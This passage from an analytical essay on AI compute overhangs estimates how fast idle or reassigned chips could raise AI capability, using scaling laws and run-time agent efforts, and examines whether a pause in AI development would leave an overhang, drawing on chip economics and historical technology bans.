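Prefabricated modules are one way around the problem. ambitioncapital's *The Race for the Warm Shell* describes shipping-container-sized modules from the data center company Crusoe that contain racks, power equipment and cooling. Crusoe can deploy them in as little as three months. Each handles about one megawatt, so the roughly 600 GB300 racks that Amazon was receiving each month would fill about 80 modules. The modules would still need an electricity supply.

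### Switching chips that already run

Chips in use already have power, cooling and a network, so their owner can switch them to another job by changing the software. Engineers save the current job's progress, stop it, and load another model and its data. Within one company, this probably takes hours or days.

Handing chips to another company takes longer, but far less time than building a site. When Anthropic announced its Colossus 1 deal on 6 May 2026, it expected access to more than 220,000 GPUs "within the month", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. Epoch AI assumes Anthropic was using them by 1 June. xAI took about 15 months to build the site to that size. The contract terms that Willison (2026) quotes let capacity grow over May and June, so Anthropic may have gained access to some of the chips after 1 June.

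SpaceX could spare Colossus 1 partly because it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. Most developers would have to take chips away from other work to do the same.

#### Customers

A developer that moves chips from inference to training loses revenue immediately, and some customers will switch to a rival. It can reduce these losses by moving only some of the chips, lowering usage limits, or training at hours when few people use its models. Developers under pressure have recently favored inference instead. For example, Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits on the day it announced the SpaceX deal.

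#### Contracts

SpaceX can end its agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, but it would lose Anthropic's rent. Under its contract with Google, either side can give 90 days' notice to end it only after 31 December 2026, according to *SpaceX* by robonomics.

CoreWeave's customers have take-or-pay contracts, so they must pay for the chips whether or not they use them. A developer with such a contract can switch its rented chips to training without paying more rent, but CoreWeave can't rent those chips to anyone else until the contract ends.

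#### Experiments

Stopping experiments costs the least money in the short run, because no customer is paying for them. But developers use small experiments to decide how to train their large models. A company that put all its research chips into one training run would have to rely on what it already knew, and a mistake in that run would be very expensive. It could go without experiments for a few weeks more easily than for a year.

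### One training run across several sites

Reassigned chips are often spread across several sites, which makes it harder to use them all for one model. Suppose two identical sites train a trillion-parameter model together over a link that carries 400 gigabits per second. In each training step, the sites process different text and then exchange their corrections to every parameter. At two bytes per parameter, the exchange takes 40 seconds.

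If the calculation takes 20 seconds and the sites can't calculate while they exchange, each step takes 60 seconds. One site alone could do the same step in 40 seconds, so adding the second site would slow the training. A link ten times as fast would cut the step to 24 seconds, but few sites have one ready.

Developers can also have sites exchange results less often. If two sites each train their own copy of the model for 100 steps before averaging the results, the exchange adds less than half a second per step. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the model may improve less with each step. Methods like this take practice, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues single out Google as the master of training across data centers. A company rushing to try it for the first time would probably waste much of its extra computing power.

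Many other kinds of work are easy to split across sites. Each site can answer customers with its own copy of the model, and small experiments need only a few racks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Most sites can generate attempts and send the text and scores to one central cluster, which updates the model. Sending out a new copy of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take only 20 seconds over the same link.

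A developer can therefore make good use of scattered chips without using them for its main training run. It can serve customers and run experiments at smaller sites, which frees its largest cluster for that run. This works only if the largest cluster is big enough for the run, because a hundred small sites can't easily replace that cluster.

### How long each kind of reserve would take

The table combines the cases above. The times for switching a developer's own chips are rough estimates.

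| Kind of reserve | Time to activate | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Stored racks with a suitable site ready | A few weeks to 3 months | Installation, cabling and testing |
| Stored racks with a nearly finished building | About 3 to 12 months | Late cooling and electrical equipment |
| Stored racks with no site | 4 to 8 months at xAI's pace, often 2 to 3 years or more | Grid connections, transformers, permits and labor |
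| Stored air-cooled servers | Weeks to months | Space and power in ordinary halls |
| A developer's own inference chips | Hours to days | Lost revenue and customers |
| A developer's own research chips | Hours to days | Lost experiments and a riskier training run |
| Chips rented to another company | About 3 months with a notice clause, otherwise until the contract ends | Contracts and lost rent |
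| Running chips at many sites, for one training run | Days with fast links and tested software, otherwise months | Slow links between sites and lack of practice |

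## How large a jump in capability would the reserve produce?

If a fifth of the world's AI chips are idle, switching them on would raise the computing power in use by 25 percent. If the total doubles every 10 months, the industry adds that much in about three months.

Three months is also about how long those chips would have been waiting. If installation takes three months, switching on every waiting chip gives the world the computing power today that it would otherwise have in three months. A reserve that comes from a delay is therefore worth about as much growth as the delay is long:

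| Idle share of all chips | Rise in running power if all start | Equivalent growth at a 10-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.5 months |
| 20% | 25% | 3.2 months |
| 34% | 52% | 6 months |
| 50% | 100% | 10 months |

The gain would also fade. Suppose companies switched on every idle chip today, but newly sold chips still took three months to install. No more chips would start running for three months, and by then the computing power in use would be the same as it would have been without the release. The gain would last only if companies also kept installing new chips faster.

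Most idle chips are new, and new chips are better at running AI agents than their H100-equivalents suggest. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives yearly growth rates of 4.6-fold for agent capacity and 2.6-fold for computing power. At those rates, releasing a three-month reserve would raise agent capacity by 46 percent and computing power by 27 percent. The larger increase in agent capacity would still equal only three months of growth, because agent capacity was also growing faster.

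### A reserve in one company's hands

A single developer could gain much more, because it would add the reserve to a smaller base. At the end of 2025, about 4 million H100-equivalents were idle and OpenAI was using about 1.74 million. With all of the idle chips, OpenAI would have had 3.3 times as much computing power. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing triples each year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, the reserve would have equaled about 13 months of growth for OpenAI.

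No company owns all the idle chips, so Google is a more realistic case. Epoch AI estimates that Google's undeployed chips had about as much computing power as DeepMind was using. Giving them all to DeepMind would have roughly doubled the lab's computing power, which equals about eight months of growth if computing power triples each year.

A single training run could grow by a larger factor than the developer's total compute, because most of a developer's chips are used to serve customers and run experiments. A developer that uses 5 percent of its chips for its largest run could make that run 20 times larger by reassigning the rest, without adding new chips. The size of a training run can therefore depend more on how a developer divides the chips it is already running than on how many it has in storage.

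### What more training compute buys

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before. Researchers have compared many training runs and found that loss falls with compute in a regular way, known as a scaling law:

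Loss = L₀ + k ÷ C^a

Here C is the training compute, and k and a are constants. L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. A widely used scaling law that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 implies that a is about 0.15. Ten times more compute then removes about 29 percent of the loss above L₀. Another tenfold increase removes 29 percent of what is left, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and reduces the loss by less.

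Better training methods can have the same effect as more chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, meaning performance per operation, improves about threefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests of AI ability into a single scale and got a higher figure, about sixfold a year. Both rates can be used to express an increase in compute as months of algorithmic progress:

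| Increase in training compute | Cut in avoidable loss | Months of progress at 3-fold a year | Months of progress at 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 3% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 2-fold | 10% | 8 | 5 |
| 3.3-fold | 16% | 13 | 8 |
| 10-fold | 29% | 25 | 15 |
| 31-fold | 40% | 38 | 23 |

If a fifth of all chips were idle and every developer got an equal share of them for larger training runs, each run would be 1.25 times as large. The effect would be hard to notice among the ordinary differences between one model and the next.

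#### From loss to ability

A lower loss doesn't bring a fixed gain in ability. Anthropic measures ability with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's data, describes an internal model from August 2026 that had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a lower index score (175.8 against 177.4).

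OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model from early 2025, scored 137 on this index, 10 points more than the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4o, the extra compute raised the score by about as much as Anthropic gained in less than half a year, between Claude Fable 5 (169.9), released in June 2026, and Fable 5.2 (179.4). That is much less time than the 15 to 25 months in the table, but the table covers only algorithmic progress, while Anthropic's gains came from several sources.

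The link between loss and ability may also be weakening. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate by the testing organization METR that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Progress on measures of ability didn't speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 149, which was 22 points higher. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of computing power, but small, scattered sites can supply much of it, so a reserve that is useless for one giant pretraining run could still make models more capable.

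### Why developers don't train larger models already

Suppose a developer used a million H100-equivalents for one training run. At its peak, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and large runs often reach about 40 percent of the peak. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds:

1,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3 × 10^27 operations

With 8-bit numbers, the total could be twice as high.

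Anthropic's recent models used far less compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

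About 32,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. Those chips would provide less than 3 percent of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The million-chip run would be about 31 times as large.

#### The case that an overhang already exists

These figures can be read as evidence of a large overhang in chips that are already running. In the table, a 31-fold increase in compute is equivalent to about two to three years of algorithmic progress. A developer could get that gain from a single run, without waiting for a new building or power connection.

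The gap may be narrower for the largest models, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 might have used 3 × 10^26 operations and that Anthropic's next large model would use about 1.5 × 10^27. If so, the million-chip run would be ten times as large as Fable 5's but only twice as large as the next model's. These are an outsider's guesses, but they suggest that developers may soon use up much of this overhang through normal growth.

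#### The case that larger runs are a poor use of chips

Developers also have good reasons to keep runs small. Under the usual scaling laws, the best use of 31 times more compute is to train a model about 5.6 times larger on about 5.6 times more text. Each word the larger model produced would cost about 5.6 times as much. A developer with millions of customers would pay that extra cost every day, and might also struggle to find enough good text for training.

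Long training runs also become outdated before they finish. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the methods available at the end of a 90-day run could produce the same model with 36 percent less compute. A developer may gain more by using its chips for experiments, because a better method reduces the compute needed for every later run. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. He also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single run.

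Developers' behavior supports this second reading. They compete fiercely and have enough chips for much larger runs, so they would probably have done them if the results were worth the cost. But their choices reflect what customers will pay for. A company that wanted a model only for its own research, or a government that wanted one for military use, could accept much higher running costs. Either could probably get a real jump in ability from existing chips, though the scaling laws suggest each further gain would be very expensive.

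### Computing power at run time

A developer can also get more out of a finished model by running more copies of it or letting each copy work for longer. This needs no new training run, so a reserve of chips would have an effect as soon as it was available.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once, and that OpenAI put the computing cost in the millions of dollars. The agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours converting it into a form a computer could check. If every agent worked the whole time, they did about 100 years of continuous work in less than four days.

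The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, using AI heavily. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumors of a solution, and Buckmaster asked whether its model had been trained on their drafts. OpenAI denies having seen their work. If the agents did benefit from that work, computing power alone achieved less in the 88 hours than it appears.

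The hardware was modest by the industry's standards. If the computing cost $5 million at $5 per chip-hour, it took a million chip-hours, or about 11,000 chips running for 88 hours. If these were Blackwell chips, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, they equaled about 28,000 H100s. An idle reserve of 11 million H100-equivalents, the rough estimate for the end of 2026, could support nearly 400 such efforts at once, but the 41 million already running could support more than 1,400.

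The problem therefore hadn't gone unsolved for lack of chips. OpenAI said a "step change" in its internal model's performance had helped persuade it to try. Extra chips would let a developer attack more problems at once, but they would help much less if its model wasn't good enough.

A simple formula shows when more attempts help. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then:

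Chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success, and 25 percent more attempts raise this to 71 percent. If each attempt has a 1 in a million chance, the same increase raises the overall chance only from 1.0 to 1.2 percent. A better model that raised the chance per attempt from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 would help far more than any plausible reserve of chips. Agents that share partial results can do better than these figures suggest. The figures also assume that someone can recognize a correct answer, which is easier in mathematics than in most other work.

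The number of agents the world's chips can run also depends on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on models that need little compute. If a fifth of the chips in that estimate were idle, switching them on would provide up to 400 million of those agents. But a more capable model needs more compute, so the same chips would run far fewer agents of the kind that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

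### A software advance on every chip

The strongest case for a sudden jump is a better algorithm that makes all existing chips more productive. If 41 million H100-equivalents are running and a new method triples what each can do, that is like adding another 82 million, more than seven times the idle reserve, without needing new electricity. Developers can use a better training method in their next training run, and a more efficient way of running models cuts costs immediately.

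This is close to Sandberg's original idea of a hardware overhang, except that today's developers already use their hardware heavily. They could still use it much more efficiently.

Past gains in algorithmic efficiency were large but gradual. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) calculates how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Hardware efficiency would have improved 11-fold over the same period at the rate of Moore's law. Hardware and algorithmic gains multiply, so the combined gain would have been about 480-fold.

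A 25 percent increase in computing power equals only about 1.5 to 2.4 months of algorithmic progress at recent rates. A sudden jump would require several years of improvement within weeks or months. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through the work of AI itself.

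#### How much of the progress came from algorithms

The usual estimates of algorithmic progress are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some statistical assumptions could alter them by almost a factor of ten. It adds that better training data may account for most of the improvement. Gains from better data are harder to transfer to other work than gains from a new algorithm, because better data for one subject may not help with another.

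Many algorithms also work best at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer, the type behind most of today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with training compute. Scale-dependent innovations like this accounted for close to 90 percent of the efficiency gains through 2023 that the study could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Progress for small models was much slower than earlier estimates implied.

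Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how an algorithm's benefit can grow with scale. A method might save only 10 percent of the compute in a training run of 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. More chips and a better algorithm can therefore increase each other's value. A developer that discovered such a method and could quickly move many chips into a larger run would gain more than the scaling laws for its old method predict.

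The largest companies would probably gain first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of greater efficiency. More developers can reach a given level of performance, and each can get better performance from a fixed budget. If everyone learns of a more efficient method at the same time, the developers with the most computing power still reach new capabilities first. If one company keeps the method secret, its lead could grow faster.

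### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems could produce the software advances themselves. Better systems would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more and better systems. If this cycle were fast enough, capability could rise very quickly on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

Parts of the cycle have already begun. Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, though humans still supervised that work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that at OpenAI, contributors to the coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

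Whether the cycle speeds up or fades depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Davidson describes a common way to estimate this:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. More chips would speed up the research in either case, but in this model they wouldn't change r. Releasing a reserve could therefore make an explosion arrive sooner, but it couldn't cause one that wasn't already possible.

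Some algorithms improve efficiency more in larger training runs, which complicates the estimate. Developers found new methods while their training runs were growing, so part of the measured gain came from extra compute that a fixed stock of chips wouldn't provide. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have improved about 3.3-fold. If the company tested its new methods with only 10^25 operations, it might find a 2.5-fold gain.

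Davidson considers the correction small. In this example, it lowers the yearly growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter. That would make little difference if r were 2, but it would lower an estimate of 1.2 to about 0.9, which is enough to turn a predicted explosion into a slowdown. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the measurements needed to tell.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, reports that the most important past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If that remains true, AI researchers with plenty of ideas will still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. A reserve would then be more valuable to an automated laboratory than to an ordinary developer, because the number of experiments the laboratory could run would limit its progress.

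### Methods that leave large clusters stranded

New methods could also make existing chips less useful. In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks what would happen if the best way to train AI no longer suited clusters of up to about a million GPUs. These clusters work well only when thousands of chips can share the work.

AI development could shift toward search, in which a model explores many possible answers and learns from the best. Search divides easily among separate machines, so large clusters would remain useful, though their owners might have paid about 20 percent too much to put all the chips in one place. Gwern warns that models could then become much more intelligent as soon as their owners gave them more computing power. OpenAI's 10,000 agents fit this pattern better than they fit a traditional training run.

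Training could instead become highly serial, with each step depending on the result of the one before. A model might learn from one carefully chosen example at a time, for instance. A few dozen or a hundred GPUs could then be enough for the main run, and adding more would slow it down because the chips would wait for messages from each other. The rest of the cluster could run older models but couldn't help train the new one.

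The advantage would go to whoever had the fastest individual chips. Gwern's example is Cerebras, which makes one giant chip to do work otherwise spread across many smaller ones. If such a chip completed each step 50 times faster than a GPU, a run that took it six months would take the GPU 25 years. A rival couldn't catch up by switching on a million idle GPUs.

Gwern considers this serial future less than 25 percent likely. Even if it happens, the idle GPUs could become valuable again after training. A company with a few fast serial chips could use them to train a competitive model slowly, then run many copies of it on its ordinary GPUs.

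## Would a pause in AI development let an overhang build up?

If companies take three months to install new chips, the chips that are waiting are worth about three months of growth in computing power. A law that stopped developers from training more capable models for two years could create a much larger reserve. Opponents of a pause argue that this would make it dangerous:

1. Governments or companies stop the training of more capable AI models.
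2. Chip designers and factories carry on, so there are more chips each year, and better ones.
3. By the end of the pause, developers could train with far more computing power than their last models used.
4. When the pause ends, they all do so at once, and capability leaps.
5. Researchers and governments then have less time to find and fix problems than steady progress would have given them.

### Who made the argument

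Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Altman thought it would be safest to reach AGI soon and then improve it slowly, and that reaching it soon would make slow improvement more likely "due to less of a compute overhang".

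This was an argument for short timelines, not directly against a pause. It was also unclear which overhang Altman meant. A commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* suggested he might have meant the room for improving the first AGI's algorithms, which has little to do with the supply of chips. The newsletter article *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* later argued that Altman's own plans to expand chip production contradicted the argument, since more chips would mean a bigger overhang.

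The argument became a standard objection to pausing after an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month halt to training the largest models. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a debate among researchers, Scott Alexander listed the compute overhang as one reason a six-month pause might leave the world worse off. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett warned that capabilities could jump "almost overnight" when a pause ended, and that a longer pause would produce a bigger jump.

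Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) made the fullest case that a pause would let an overhang build up. Most pause proposals covered only software, because GPUs have so many other uses that banning GPU research would be politically much harder. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had from 2006 to 2021, so it would be 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty. Existing models would also improve during the pause, because cheaper hardware would let them try more ideas and check their own work.

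Belrose's essay also gives a reason to expect a smaller leap. Belrose argues that sudden jumps are unlikely in normal times because each increase in computing power brings a smaller gain than the last. These diminishing returns also apply after a pause. Under the scaling law used earlier, 16 times more training compute would remove only about 34 percent of a model's avoidable loss.

### A two-year pause in numbers

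The stock of Nvidia chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year. If that continued through a two-year pause, computing power would be about 5.3 times as high at the end as at the start. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a faster rate of 3.3-fold a year, which would make it 10.9 times as high.

But without a pause, developers would also have 5.3 times the computing power after two years, and they would have spent those years learning how to use it. A pause can't make AI more capable on a given date than uninterrupted progress would have. The dispute is about how fast developers would catch up after a pause.

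Suppose they need six months. Chip stocks would grow another 1.5-fold in that time, so the computing power available for training would rise eightfold in half a year instead of the normal two and a half years. Safety researchers would have to study and correct five times as much change each month as usual.

How much of the lost progress developers could recover depends on whether they kept improving their algorithms during the pause. The next table assumes that algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year and that training runs normally grow in line with the chip stock. Together, these two trends raise effective computing power 6.9-fold a year.

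| Work on algorithms during a two-year pause | Gain available at the end | Equivalent normal progress | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 5.3-fold | 10 months | 14 months |
| Continues at half speed | 16-fold | 17 months | 7 months |
| Continues at full speed | 48-fold | 24 months | Almost none |

Banning only large training runs would therefore be close to the worst design, because it would produce the largest leap and the shortest delay. A ban that also stopped research would produce a smaller leap and a delay of more than a year, even if chip production never slowed.

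### The slowdown debate of 2026

In a July 2026 statement called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September, and Altman and Elon Musk expressed support.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that by 2026 they were strong enough for an extra year or two of work on them to greatly reduce the risk. This partly answers the overhang argument, because time spent studying capable models may be worthwhile even if progress is faster afterwards.

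Amodei still rejects a full pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, calls one "infeasible and undesirable" because of the danger of authoritarian states building AI first, the benefits of AI, and a belief that companies can build it safely. It doesn't give an overhang as a reason. Instead of a pause, Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to help develop its successors.

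*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. It also describes a model of smaller measures, in which delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A 14-day waiting period, repeated for each new model, would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

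The six-week result resembles the last row of the table, because developers would make up about 95 percent of the lost time. It comes from a model of AI progress, not an observed pause, and Lifland thinks it slightly understates the delay. But it supports the view that halting one large training run delays progress little if everything else continues.

Other proposals would keep the chips in use but for different work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64 percent of its computing power for research and development on new capabilities and 19 percent for customers, while 7 percent is idle. Under their plan, the capabilities share would fall to 19 percent, the customers' share would rise to 51 percent, and safety research and monitoring for misuse would also get more. They estimate very roughly that a 15 percent cap on capabilities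 research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

IFP, a US policy institute, likewise suggests moving computing power and staff from risky automated research to inference and new applications. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could accept such a cap because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Parrack adds that OpenAI had already lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so we might lose little by moving at a steadier pace.

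These plans avoid idle chips, but they still create an overhang because chips serving customers can be reassigned to research. If Larsen and Dean's example company abandoned its cap, research could rise from 19 to 64 percent of its computing within days, a 3.4-fold increase. If its chip stock had also grown 2.3-fold during a year of pacing, its research computing would reach 7.7 times the level on the first day of the cap. The company would have to take that computing power from paying customers, so the shift may be slower than the hardware allows.

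### Would factories keep making chips?

Every version of the argument relies on the second step, in which chip production continues. AI Impacts questions this step in its essay on overhangs in other technologies, because AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only market for TPUs. If a pause reduced demand, companies would design and make fewer chips than they otherwise would.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If the stock grew 2.3-fold over the past year, 1.3 of every 2.3 chips in use, counted by computing power, were sold in that year. The table shows what happens over a two-year pause if yearly sales, measured in the same way, keep growing or do not:

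| Yearly sales during the pause | Computing power after two years | Equivalent growth at 2.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep growing as before | 5.3-fold | 24 months |
| Stay at last year's level | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| Fall by half | 1.6-fold | 6 months |
| Stop | No change | None |

Sales only have to stop growing for the overhang to shrink by more than half.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects something close to the bottom of the table. The essay opposes a pause for almost the opposite reason to Belrose's. Recent progress has depended on ever larger investment, which a pause would interrupt. The result would probably be an "AI winter", a long period with little money or interest, in which only the general improvement of computer chips continued. If so, a pause would do lasting damage to AI development but leave little overhang.

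Investors were less pessimistic about the milder slowdown that Amodei proposed. Shares in the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung still fell by more than 6 percent and 4 percent on 14 September 2026, the first trading day after the essay appeared, according to Wallstreetcn. Billy Leung of the fund company Global X said the chief executives' statements wouldn't directly change spending on chips, power and data centers, and that companies might shift from building to making money from what they had. Gary Tan of Allspring doubted that the rest of the industry would slow down.

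Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, points out that a coordinated slowdown could reduce what AI developers spend on successive research cycles while they pay for the infrastructure to serve customers. There is no public evidence that this motivated the calls for a slowdown, but it means that a developer could spend less on research during one and still buy chips.

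The size of the overhang also depends on how long the pause lasts. Because companies order chips and buildings up to two years ahead, a six-month pause would barely affect production, but the stock would grow only about 1.5-fold. A ten-year pause could in theory produce an enormous overhang, but buyers would have time to cancel orders and chipmakers would have time to switch their factories to other products. Belrose's largest figures are for the longest pauses, when steady production is least plausible.

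### Rents and loans during a pause

Whether production continues depends on whether buyers can still earn a return on new chips, and so on what a pause does to rents.

At the end of 2025, five leading developers used about 38 percent of the world's running AI chips. If they all used 64 percent of their computing power for capabilities research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, a ban on that research would free about 24 percent of the world's running chips and increase the supply for all other uses by about a third. The world's total supply, which grows 2.3-fold a year, normally increases by a third in four months.

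Customers might absorb this fairly quickly. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output, measured in tokens, was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. If that continued during a pause, rents might dip for a few months and then recover. Chips would keep much of their value, companies would order more, and the overhang would grow. But the chips would be in use for inference, so developers would have to give up revenue to train models on them.

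Demand might also grow more slowly, because customers would no longer get better models every few months. Parekh reported a cut of about 29 percent in SpaceX's Blackwell rent as Anthropic was handing back chips. This gives some idea of how rents respond when a large renter needs less, though US curbs on Chinese companies may also have contributed to the cut.

Suppose a pause lowered H100 rents by 30 percent at once, and rents then kept falling by 25 percent a year. The H100 in the worked example would lose half its value:

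| Rents during the pause | Value of the H100 |
|---|---|
| No pause: start at $2.74 an hour and fall 25 percent a year | $26,000 |
| Drop 30 percent at once, then fall 25 percent a year | $13,000 |
| Drop 30 percent at once, then stay flat for five years | $29,500 |

The value falls by a larger percentage than the rent because running costs stay the same. In the second case, eight H100s would be worth about $104,000. The borrower in the earlier loan example still owed $117,000 on eight chips after two years, so the chips would no longer cover the loan. Lenders would demand higher interest or refuse new loans. Neoclouds depend on borrowing, so they would order fewer chips, and some of the overhang would never build up.

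In the third case, the pause discourages chipmakers from developing better chips, so old ones stop becoming obsolete. An H100 is then worth slightly more than before the pause, even though it rents for less. But without better chips, most of the feared overhang disappears too.

Chips are therefore unlikely to hold their value while a large overhang builds up. The overhang grows fastest when factories make many better chips, which is also when existing chips lose value fastest. The exception is a pause in which demand for inference grows quickly enough to keep chip rents up despite the new supply. That was plausible in late 2026, when customers were using far more AI than a year earlier, though their spending was growing much more slowly than their use.

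Owners would still have little reason to store chips until the pause ended, because they could rent them out at low prices in the meantime and switch them to training afterwards.

### Have other technologies had an overhang?

A researcher at AI Impacts looked for historical overhangs in several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from 21 case studies and a 135-entry database. The researcher looked for steady growth, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. A case counted as an overhang only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, caused the pause, and some important input kept improving during it. The researcher reported finding none.

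The closest case to a hardware overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963. By then, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and the first record by a jet-powered car began two years of extremely rapid progress. This fits the overhang argument, with engines in place of chips. But the burst soon ended, and the records never quite returned to the old trend. Record-breaking cars are also a hobby costing at most tens of millions of dollars and account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, whereas AI chips depend on AI for their market.

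Two graphs showed the pattern expected from an overhang, a slowdown followed by faster progress, but no outside ban caused either slowdown. The performance of optical cables paused and then caught up because one generation of the technology needed three inventions at the same time. Progress in particle accelerators slowed whenever an old design reached its limits and sped up with a new one.

Bans that governments later lifted fit the question better, but there are few of them. US Prohibition banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved. Americans drank less after it ended than before it began, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in production costs, though AI Impacts found no direct cost data. Biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and a year later replaced the ban with strict guidelines, some of which still apply. Supporters of lighter nuclear regulation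 hope construction costs will fall tenfold, to the level of the 1960s, but they don't expect costs to drop at once to where the old trend would have taken them by now.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons an overhang might not follow a ban. Temporary bans tend to become permanent or to be only partly lifted. A ban also reduces demand for the banned technology's input and drives away investors and, more slowly, talented people, who may not return. AI Impacts concludes that an overhang after an AI pause is plausible but shouldn't be the default expectation.

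#### Objections to the study

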